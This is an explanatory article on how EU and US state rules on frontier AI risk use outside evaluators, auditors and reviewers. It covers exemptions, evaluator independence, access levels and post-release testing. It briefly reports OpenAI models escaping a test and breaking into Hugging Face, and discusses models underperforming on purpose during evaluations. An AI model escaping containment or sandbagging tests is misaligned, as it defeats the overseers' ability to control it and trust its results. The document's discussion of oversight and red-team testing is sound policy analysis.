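# Outside Assessors in EU and US State Rules on Frontier AI Risk

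## What an outside assessor can be asked to do

In the regulation of advanced AI, an outside assessor is a person or body independent of a developer that helps judge how dangerous the developer's model is. Three sets of rules now give outside assessors a role: the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU rules concern systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. The two state laws concern catastrophic risk, a defined class of harm involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

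The argument for outside assessors starts from the fact that a regulator mostly learns what the developer reports. The developer runs the tests, writes up the results and decides on release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. An open letter to EU leaders that autumn made the same complaint more generally. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the letter as arguing that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations.

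### From a test to a decision

The Code's Safety and Security chapter gives a detailed official account of how a developer should assess such a risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text. A model that is good at programming and might help somebody carry out cyberattacks can illustrate the steps.

The developer first lists the large-scale harms that could come from the model. The Code requires four on every list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; cyber offence; and large-scale manipulation of people. The developer then writes scenarios for each risk. For cyber offence, one scenario might describe a small criminal gang with little expertise using the model to find a flaw in a hospital's network and write code to exploit it. Another might describe a skilled team using the model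 to hit hundreds of targets at once. The Code counts both as cyber offence because it covers lower barriers for attackers as well as greater damage by already capable ones. A scenario missing at this stage will probably stay missing, because the later steps build on the list.

Model evaluations come next. They test what a model can do, tends to do, or can be pushed into doing. For the programming model, testers might set up practice networks with known flaws and count how many the model breaks into. The count means little if the testers don't try hard to draw out the model's abilities, so companies that have signed the Code must do this with at least as much skill as the relevant attackers would. They must also guard against the model underperforming on purpose, and test safeguards, such as filters and trained refusals, by trying to get round them. They also gather evidence that isn't specific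 to the model, such as records of past attacks, the abilities of rival models already on sale, and interviews with experts.

Risk modelling tries to trace how a harm would come about. A gang that wants to use an AI model to attack a hospital, for example, has to get an account, get past the model's refusals, find a flaw in the hospital's software, break in and reach an important system before staff notice. For each step, the assessor estimates how much the model adds to what the gang could have done with older tools. A hacking test helps with one or two of these estimates. The rest depend on how quickly hospitals patch their software and how many gangs would try, which no test of the model measures.

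The developer then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The Code allows this estimate to be a single word such as "moderate", a pair of words ("unlikely", "high impact"), or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. It is much harder for an outsider to show that "moderate" is wrong than to dispute a range of percentages.

In the last step, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. It compares its findings with criteria it wrote down beforehand, usually tiers of model capability, and leaves a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. If the risk is too high, it has to hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards, and go through the steps again. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers set the acceptable level themselves. They have to set it in advance,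 however, so they cannot quietly move it when a release date approaches.

An outside assessor can be hired to check a developer's test or to check the conclusion the developer draws from it. It matters which, because the conclusion can be wrong even when the test result is right. Suppose a model breaks into 12 of 40 practice networks, and the developer concludes that a major attack with the model's help is unlikely. The count of 12 may be correct, but the developer may have undercounted the gangs that might use the model, or trusted a filter that attackers will get past within a week.

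### Evaluators, auditors and reviewers

Outsiders can contribute at almost any step. For example, security experts may help write the scenarios or sit on a panel that comments on the estimate. Three roles go beyond advice, and people often conflate them as "third-party assessment".

An external evaluator tests the model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards. In the cyber case, the evaluator is the team that sets up the 40 networks or spends two weeks trying to get the model to do things it normally refuses to do. The evaluator supplies evidence, but the developer interprets it, and the evaluator may never see the resulting estimate.

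An auditor checks whether the developer did what the law or the developer's own framework says, such as whether it ran the promised cyber tests at the promised stage of development and whether the right executive signed off. Auditing is attractive because these questions can be answered, but a developer with a poor framework can follow it exactly and pass. The nearest thing in the Code is "assurance", one of four risk responsibilities that signatories have to allocate, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Assurance is a little wider than auditing, since it concerns whether the developer's processes are adequate as well as whether staff followed them. It still concerns processes, though, and a good process can produce a bad estimate for a particular model.

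An outside reviewer judges whether the developer's risk conclusion follows from its evidence. The reviewer of the cyber assessment might run no tests, and instead read the results, scenarios and reasoning to judge whether a result of 12 out of 40, with these safeguards and these attackers, supports a conclusion of "unlikely". Unlike an evaluator, who needs access to the model, a reviewer needs access to the developer's argument, including the parts the developer would rather not publish.

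One organisation can do more than one of these jobs, sometimes in the same engagement. A sentence like "external experts assessed the model before release" could describe any of them, so a reader has to find out which job the experts did.

### The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The EU's rules have a binding layer and a voluntary one. The binding layer is Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to belong to that class once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. CSET lists four duties under the article: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. None of the four mentions outside assessors. The voluntary layer is the Code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. A company that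 signs the Code can show compliance with Article 55 by following its safety chapter, which normally requires the company to have outside evaluators test the model before release.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The others are IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI signed only the safety chapter. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the list. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies have to follow the safety chapter in practice, because its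 chairs assumed when drafting it that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties.

A provider that does not sign the Code is still bound by Article 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), it must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. The Commission also expects it to explain why those measures are enough, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. It may face more requests for information and for access to its models than a signatory would. The Code is therefore something of a benchmark even for Meta, which could decide against outside evaluators but would presumably have to explain what it does instead. Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time.

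The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic, among other things, how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents, Uuk notes.

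California's SB 53 is a statute, so no developer within its scope can opt out. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The provisions on outsiders apply only to large frontier developers, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they manage catastrophic risk, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. Both documents must cover the use of third parties. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and a large developer's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation. SB 1047, a stricter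 bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits by independent third parties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists those audits among the provisions left out of the new law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and then, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law, and it covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. The two laws differ mainly in enforcement. A new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act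 and can write rules under it, and large developers will pay for the office. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Commentary from before March 2026 describes an earlier, harsher version of the Act. In 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum reported a ban on deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and penalties of up to $30 million.

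President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the two state laws as prime targets.

### What to ask of each rule

A rule may require outside assessment, or it may only require the developer to describe any that it commissions. A duty to describe is useful because customers, journalists and prosecutors can hold a company to what it has published, but the company still decides how much outside work to commission and of what kind.

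A developer that picks and pays its own assessor has reason to prefer a lenient one, and an assessor has reason to be lenient if it hopes for more work. But letting the developer choose also has practical grounds, since few people can test a frontier model for hacking ability and a developer can reasonably be cautious about who gets access to an unreleased model. Much therefore depends on whether a regulator approves the candidates, or at least sees the developer's reasons for its choice.

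An outside assessor can be asked to judge the model, the developer's compliance, or the developer's conclusion about risk. What the assessor judges is the easiest of the three questions to overlook, because a rule can look demanding on the other two and still be weak on this one. A law could require outside testing and give the developer no say in who does it. But if the tester only has to report 12 networks out of 40, the developer is still the only one to have judged whether an attack is "unlikely".

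## The EU Code: outside testing before a model is released

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and other experts, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" unless one of two exceptions applies (Appendix 3.5).

Outside tests are required in addition to the company's own, so a company cannot hand all its testing to a contractor. The duty applies to each risk separately. A biosecurity firm's check on whether a model helps with pathogens does not satisfy the duty on cyber offence, so a company may need several evaluators to cover the four risks on the Code's list. Outside evaluators have to meet the same technical standard as internal teams. Their results should hold up both inside and outside the test setting, other researchers should be able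 to reproduce them, and the evaluators should have tried seriously to draw out what the model can do.

All this is part of the full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment when something undermines its case that the risk is acceptable, though it can reuse the parts that still hold. The signatory also runs lighter checks during development, such as automated tests at set points in training, which don't have to involve outsiders. The appendix also doesn't require a signatory to wait for outside testing before its own staff start using a new model.

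### When a company can skip outside testing

A company can skip the outside tests for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Appendix 2 sets the conditions.

Either the reference model was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or a full assessment found its risk acceptable and the AI Office has its Model Report (the safety and security report that signatories write on each model). The company must also know the reference model well. It is assumed to know its own models well enough, but for anyone else's it needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters (the numerical values set during training). In practice, that rules out most rivals' closed models. There must also be no other good reason to think that the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

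The company then compares the new model with the reference model. It must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error, although the company may disregard small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. Because benchmarks are noisy and the company may lack information about the reference model, it must leave a wide enough safety margin.

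Suppose a new version of the programming model from the hospital example scores the same as its predecessor on biology benchmarks and much higher on hacking ones. If nothing else about it raises the biological risk, the company can skip the outside biology tests, but it still needs outside evaluators for cyber offence.

The company makes this judgement itself and justifies it in the Model Report. The weak point is the reliance on lightweight benchmarks. If the old and new models both score 98%, the scores are very little help in judging which is more dangerous. Such a benchmark would arguably fail the Code's requirement that benchmarks be state of the art. The condition about differences between the models should also help, but it covers only differences the company knows of, and a company may find some only by running the more demanding tests it hopes to skip.

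A company probably can't string exemptions together. In such a chain, version B would be exempted by comparison with version A, then serve as the reference for version C, with a small and supposedly immaterial gain each time. The appendix doesn't expressly forbid this, but a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the appendix elsewhere treats an exempt model as having skipped parts of it. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

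A company can also skip outside testing if it looks for an evaluator and fails to appoint one. It must have started its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must also account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The natural way to do this is to widen the safety margin. For example, a company that holds a model back once it reaches a certain hacking score might, without an outside test, also hold back a model just under that score. However, the Code doesn't say how large the adjustment should be, and a company could claim to have complied by writing a sentence about uncertainty and changing nothing.

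"Fail to appoint" also covers more cases than "fail to find". A company might find an excellent evaluator, offer three days of access and be turned down. It would be hard to call that a genuine search, but the AI Office would have to argue the point after the fact.

How often companies can use this exception depends on how many qualified evaluators there are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that their number is still small enough to be a constraint. Small and medium-sized signatories can ask the AI Office for support.

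### Who picks the evaluator

The signatory does. The AI Office neither approves candidates nor keeps a list that companies must choose from. The appendix sets three qualifications:

- significant expertise in the risk, along with technical skill and experience in evaluating models;
- suitable information security, both internal and external;
- an agreement to protect commercially confidential information, if the evaluator needs to see any.

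Measure 7.4 requires the company to explain in the Model Report how these qualifications justify its choice of outside evaluator, or to show which exception applied if it used none. The company must also attach any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publication.

The AI Office gets the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, so it cannot use the report to object to an evaluator beforehand. A company that the office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once. The interim version must explain how the company decided to go ahead with the release, but not why it chose its evaluator, so the office might not learn that until three weeks after the model is released.

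Under the Code's glossary, a person or body counts as "independent external" only if it doesn't depend on the signatory, or on the signatory's subsidiaries and associates, for its finances, operations or management. The person or body must also be free from the signatory's control in reaching its conclusions, and contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies must help ensure this.

An evaluator paid by the signatory can probably meet this definition if it could afford to lose the client. On a strict reading, any fee is a financial tie, so only government institutes and evaluators funded by donations or other clients would qualify. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text, because contractual safeguards presuppose a contract, and under Appendix 3.4 signatories engage evaluators and supply them with resources. Dependence also ordinarily means needing something.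 An evaluator with an income of €10 million a year would survive the loss of a €200,000 client, but one with an income of €300,000 probably wouldn't, and it is hard to see the smaller one as financially independent. The Code sets no threshold for dependence, whether by share of income or by any other measure.

Money may not be the main problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers keep a lot of contractual leverage over the terms of an evaluation, and that evaluators need good relations with them to get access to the next model. An evaluator that charges nothing may still soften a finding to protect that access. This looks like operational dependence, since nobody can evaluate an unreleased frontier model without its developer's permission, but if it counted as such, hardly any evaluator would qualify as independent.

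An evaluator's independence therefore depends mostly on the contract. It could set a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, guarantee a right to publish, and bar the company from cutting off access because of unfavorable findings. An earlier draft of the Code promised evaluators protection from retaliation both before and after release, but the final text explicitly protects only those who test after release.

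Independence is also missing from the list of qualifications in Appendix 3.5. Under Measure 7.4, a company is supposed to explain its choice of assessor on the basis of those qualifications, so it could give a complete answer about expertise, security and confidentiality without mentioning who paid whom. The AI Office can ask about payment, but it would have to do so on its own initiative.

Closer contact between companies and evaluators makes the definition harder to apply. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding independent evaluators with privileges like those of employees. An embedded evaluator will probably see far more than a remote one, but will also depend on the company for working conditions. Disputes about publishing findings have already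 raised doubts about the independence of these evaluations.

### What the evaluator gets

Outside evaluators must receive adequate access to the model, information about it, time and other resources. Appendix 3.4 sets the same detailed requirements for them as for a company's own evaluation teams.

Where appropriate, testers' access includes the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that its developer hasn't trained to refuse requests. Access can also include the model's internals: activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text), gradients (which indicate how a small change in its parameters would change the result), and logits (its raw scores for each possible next word or word fragment).

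The information can include the model's specification and system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results. Evaluators need time to design or adapt tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Evaluators also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can spot when a software fault or a refusal has made a model look weaker than it is. The company must not store or analyse test inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission, which prevents it from training the next model on the test questions.

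Nearly all of this depends on what "adequate" and "appropriate" mean. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A company and its evaluator could easily disagree about how that applies to gradients, for example.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to make the standard concrete. They divided access into three parts (the model, information about it, and time) and combined them into three levels, each adding to the one before. They then matched the levels to the three standards in the glossary.

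| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, with the chain of thought, versions from different points in training, helpful-only versions and the option to switch off filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about the company's own test results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
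| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, probabilities of each word, responses of the safety filters | How the company ran its own evaluations, settings and tools of the released system | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients, logits and filters, and a free choice of training objective | Full internal test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

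Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for models that are a step change and whose release decision depends on the tests.

Deeper access matters mainly because a failed test is ambiguous. If an evaluator asks a model to write an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and the model produces nonsense, it may be unable to write one, may have learned not to, or may be underperforming on purpose. An evaluator with AL1 access can read the model's reasoning and test a version that doesn't refuse requests. With AL2 access, the evaluator can train the model on a few hundred exploits and see whether the ability appears, which gives a better idea of the worst case. With AL3 access, the evaluator can also examine the model's internals for signs that it is holding back. Access to word probabilities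 reduces repeated testing, because an evaluator who can see that a model gives a correct answer a probability of 3% doesn't have to ask the question hundreds of times to estimate that figure.

Giving evaluators this access also has drawbacks. They can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and criminals could use a leaked record of how to get past the filters. Company staff also have to set up and supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the parameters on their own servers, using accounts that expire, and inviting evaluators to work on site. They conclude that AL2 is feasible for frontier companies today.

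In practice, evaluators got much less than that. Charnock and colleagues drew on public information up to January 2026 and found that evaluators often had only question-and-answer access, limited information that they couldn't verify, and days for work that needed weeks. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR, an American non-profit evaluator, received a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, rather than the results themselves. Government bodies got the best access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safeguards, with documentation of how they worked and their weaknesses. No company appeared to have given an outside evaluator full access to the internals of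 a closed model.

Companies may have given evaluators more access than they disclosed, and practice has changed since January. But in November 2026, after the September commitments to embed evaluators, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* still reported limits on evaluators' information and time.

The proposed match between the levels and the Code is open to challenge and, if anything, too lenient on companies. Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum that signatories owe an evaluator, but warn that best practice may not be enough to comply. One of the Code's recitals supports this warning, as signatories recognise in it that appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Measure 3.2 also requires state-of-the-art evaluations. A company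 about to release its most capable model would struggle to argue that AL1 is enough.

### How early the work has to start

If a company follows the Code's examples and has no evaluator yet, it has to start at least 40 business days, or about two months, before it needs the results. For results on Monday 1 March 2027, the public call would run from 4 to 29 January and testing from 1 to 26 February, 20 business days each. This schedule leaves no time to compare applicants, negotiate a contract or run background checks on anyone who will have access to the unreleased parameters. Release comes later still, because the company has to work the results into its risk estimate and decide whether to go ahead.

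Both figures are examples. A company can find an evaluator without a public call, and a company that has a standing arrangement with an evaluator can skip the search. A company can also argue that a shorter test is adequate, for instance because the evaluator is rerunning a method it used on the previous model. Charnock and colleagues overstate the rule when they say at one point that the Code requires 20 business days of testing. Still, the Code presents at least 20 days as appropriate for most risks and methods, so a company that allows only five days would need to explain why.

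The call for evaluators can run while the model is still in training, but testing can't start until a nearly finished model exists. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. An evaluator that starts four weeks before release may therefore test a version that differs from the one the public gets, while one that starts a week before tests nearly the right version but has little time for anything beyond its existing tests. A company could reduce the problem by giving the evaluator an early version for four weeks and then the final version for a few days to repeat the most important tests. The appendix neither prevents nor requires this.

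### Where the evaluator's job ends

Appendix 3.5 gives outsiders one task, conducting the model evaluations that Measure 3.2 requires. Other measures assign the signatory the steps that turn test results into a decision. The signatory models how the harm could come about (Measure 3.3), estimates how likely and how severe it is (Measure 3.4), and applies its own criteria to determine whether the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1). None of these three measures mentions an outside evaluator.

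Model evaluation is a broad term in the Code. It covers human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. An outside team that runs one can produce a number that goes almost directly into the risk model, such as how much more often novices complete one step of an attack with the model's help. The glossary describes model evaluation as a technique for every stage of risk assessment. A company could therefore give outsiders a large share of the work, but an evaluator that only delivers a hacking score still meets the appendix's requirements.

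The company has to take evidence from model evaluations, including the outside tests, into account when it models the risk, estimates it and decides whether it is acceptable, though it can still give a result little weight. It also has to include all results that bear on the risk in the Model Report.

Measure 7.2 does little to change this. It requires the company to justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and to explain how it decided to go ahead, including "whether and how" the outside evaluators' input informed the decision. A company could answer that it considered the findings and judged its safeguards good enough.

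In the hospital example, suppose the evaluators also get past the model's filter in two days. The company includes this in the Model Report, but assumes that few criminal gangs would spend that long, and rates a major attack as "unlikely". The rating may be correct, but the evaluators know best how much skill those two days took, and the company doesn't have to show them the estimate or ask whether it follows from what they found.

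Outsiders can have other roles after release and in checking a company's processes, but those come from other parts of the Code.

### How the duty changed during drafting

The earlier drafts gave outside assessors a larger role. The experts published the first on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The first draft was vague but broad. It called for sufficient independent expert testing before release, for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties, and suggested that experts might also review the company's evidence and reports. For more severe risks, the company's report on a model was to include the results of an external review of its findings.

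The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was more specific. Outside assessors would carry out "relevant parts of risk assessment" if the company couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. Assessors needed either recognition from the AI Office or a set of qualifications that included sufficient independence from the company. If the company disagreed with their conclusions, it had to say so in the Model Report. The experts also encouraged companies to have outsiders assess their safety frameworks and Model Reports as a whole.

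An explanatory note in the *Second Draft* records the dispute behind these changes. Developers objected that there were too few established evaluators, that outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous, and that it could become a system of approval before release. Other participants insisted on mandatory outside testing. The experts responded to the concern about approval by pointing out that the results would go to the AI Office only at release and that companies could reject an assessor's recommendations.

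The experts went further in March 2025, when the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* committed signatories to obtaining "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", unless a model was sufficiently safe. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reported that technology industry bodies called the assessments "burdensome".

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued against the duty. Citing Recital 114, it said that the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, and that the Code therefore went beyond the law. It also said that few experts could do the work, that there was no agreed way to tell whether an outside test was valid, and that compulsory tests would use up limited resources for no clear benefit.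 It wanted the Code to encourage outside assessment only when a model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and the company could find a qualified assessor.

Some of these objections are weaker against the final Code. It makes an exception for companies that can't find an evaluator, and no evaluator can block a release. The legal argument is also somewhat weaker because the Code is voluntary and companies may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. The doubt about validity is harder to dismiss. A poor outside test can give false comfort, and the Code's qualifications concern the evaluator's skill and security more than the quality of any particular test. But the science behind internal tests is just as immature, and an outsider with different methods might catch what the company missed.

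The final text made outside testing the default but narrowed what outsiders do. A company can no longer avoid it by citing a rival's similar model that it knows only from the outside. The outsiders' work was cut from "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" to "model evaluations". The experts also removed the duty to record disagreements with outside assessors, which would have shown the AI Office where an assessor and the company had interpreted the same evidence differently.

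## The EU Code: outsiders after release, in governance and for the regulator

EU rules also bring in outsiders after a model's release, in the company's governance, in checks on its security, and when the European Commission decides to examine a model itself. The company chooses the outsiders in every case except the last.

### Testing after release

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to monitor a model for as long as it is on the market. To help with this, they must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to:

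- the version on the market that is most capable in relation to the risk in question;
- that version's chain of thought, if available;
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and its chain of thought, if available.

The company can provide access over the internet, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the model's parameters. It does not have to provide access for a risk if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" on that risk. The same exception applies before release.

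In the hospital example, an evaluator can use the public version to find out whether the filter on hacking requests holds, and can also use the version with the fewest safeguards to find out what a gang could do after getting past the filter.

The measure guarantees access but doesn't require anyone to run tests. It doesn't guarantee evaluators the computing power, engineering support or testing time that the Code requires before release, and it doesn't mention activations or other model internals. A university group could be selected but lack the staff to use its access.

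Evaluators apply, and the company chooses among them using criteria that it must publish. Applicants therefore know what the company is looking for, while evaluators seeking to test a model before release may not. But the company writes the criteria, which only have to be "suitable", and it can set different criteria, numbers of evaluators and security measures for each kind of access. It could admit fifty groups to the public version and two to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code provides no appeal for rejected applicants. It also doesn't require the company to justify these choices in its Model Report, although the company must justify its choices there for evaluators who test before release.

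Testing safeguards involves requests that would normally get a customer banned. Signatories therefore promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. Suing them or closing their accounts would presumably count. The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

- They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company expressly allows it.
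- They don't intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what they need, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as they legally can.
- They don't deliberately use the model in ways that seriously endanger the public.
- They don't use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the supply chain. Disclosure under an agreed policy and timeline doesn't count as a threat.
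- They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

For example, an evaluator could ask the model for code that breaks into a hospital's network, but would lose this protection by running it against a real hospital.

"Legal or technical" retaliation doesn't obviously include excluding an evaluator from testing the next model, which may be what evaluators fear most. The promise also seems to cover only evaluators the company gives access to under the measure, so a researcher who finds a flaw through an ordinary paid account may not be protected.

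The company writes the disclosure procedure, but the procedure cannot let it delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. The delay gives the company time to fix a flaw before criminals read about it. It can take longer if that is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. This exception is most likely to apply to the most serious findings. If an evaluator finds a way to bypass the hacking filter in ten minutes, the company has a fair argument for keeping it secret, and the Code names nobody to settle the dispute.

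A company may have to reassess the risk because of these findings. Suppose it rated a major attack as "unlikely" partly because the evaluators it hired before release needed two days to get past the filter. If the ten-minute method materially undermines that reasoning, the company has to repeat the full assessment and update its Model Report. The company first judges for itself whether the reasoning is materially undermined, but the AI Office could disagree.

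### Outside assurance for the board

Measure 8.1 deals with who is responsible for what inside a company. One responsibility is assurance, which means telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk are adequate. The Code calls for "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance".

This is the closest the Code comes to an outside check on the whole assessment. The glossary defines systemic risk assessment as everything from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable, so an outside assurance provider can look at steps that evaluators may never see. In the hospital example, the provider could ask how the company estimated the number of gangs, whether anyone outside the product team challenged the figure, and how accurate similar estimates had been. If the figure turned out to be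 one engineer's guess, the board would learn, without anyone running a test, that there was little basis for the word "unlikely".

The duty is weak, though, because the Code requires external assurance only "as appropriate" and lists outside providers, only "if available", among those who can hold responsibilities. The Code presumes that a company complies if it gives the job to somebody suitable, such as a head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit function and, "as appropriate", external assurance.

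On a stricter reading, a company without competent internal auditors might have to bring in outsiders, because the Code's definition of "appropriate" includes necessity. But the company first decides whether its own people are competent, and the Code gives no example of a case in which they wouldn't be.

The assurance provider also may not need to be independent of the company. The Code describes evaluators and security reviewers as "independent external", a defined term that excludes financial dependence on the company, but describes assurance providers only as "external". A consultancy that earns most of its income from the company would therefore seem to qualify. The measure sets no qualifications for outside providers, no minimum access for them and no schedule for their work.

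*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that the Code places no direct obligations on an external assurance provider. The company has to define, allocate and document responsibility for assurance, and the results go to its board or an equivalent body. This arrangement has some merit, because a board can overrule executives who are keen to release a model, and staff may speak more freely to an assessor whose report stays inside the company. But the AI Office may never see the report. Signatories have to attach available reports from pre-release evaluators and security reviewers to the Model Report, but the Code doesn't require them to attach assurance reports. The office would still know who holds the responsibility, because it receives the company's safety framework, which must describe this.

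At least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, a signatory to the Code must assess whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework. Checking whether it has followed the framework is a natural job for an outside auditor, but here too the company can do both assessments itself.

In October 2026, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret this part of the Code. It focuses on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a detailed checklist. The report may eventually make it harder to interpret "as appropriate" as "optional".

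### Security reviews

The company's risk estimate for the hospital scenario probably assumes that the gang doesn't steal the model. If it stole the parameters, the gang could run the model without the company's filter and train it not to refuse. Signatories therefore set a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers they intend to keep out. These must include criminals and other non-state attackers, whom the glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

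Appendix 4.5 calls for regular independent external security reviews, but only "if internal expertise is inadequate" and "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". Since the company judges its own expertise, a large developer with a strong security team can probably skip them. A company can also replace the reviews with another measure that achieves the same objective, if it justifies this in its Model Report. Signatories don't have to apply any of these security measures to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

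The appendix also calls for bug bounties, which reward members of the public for finding security flaws. These outsiders look for individual flaws in public-facing systems and don't judge the company's security as a whole.

A security reviewer checks whether the company's protections meet its Security Goal, which the company sets itself. A company that underestimated foreign intelligence services could therefore get a good review of its defences against criminals. The review would still be useful for judging the risk estimate, because it tests the assumption that the model won't leave the company's systems, but it wouldn't show whether the rest of the estimate is sound.

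### The Commission's own experts

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to have a general-purpose model evaluated even if its provider objects. This power applies to all providers, including those that have not signed the Code, such as Meta.

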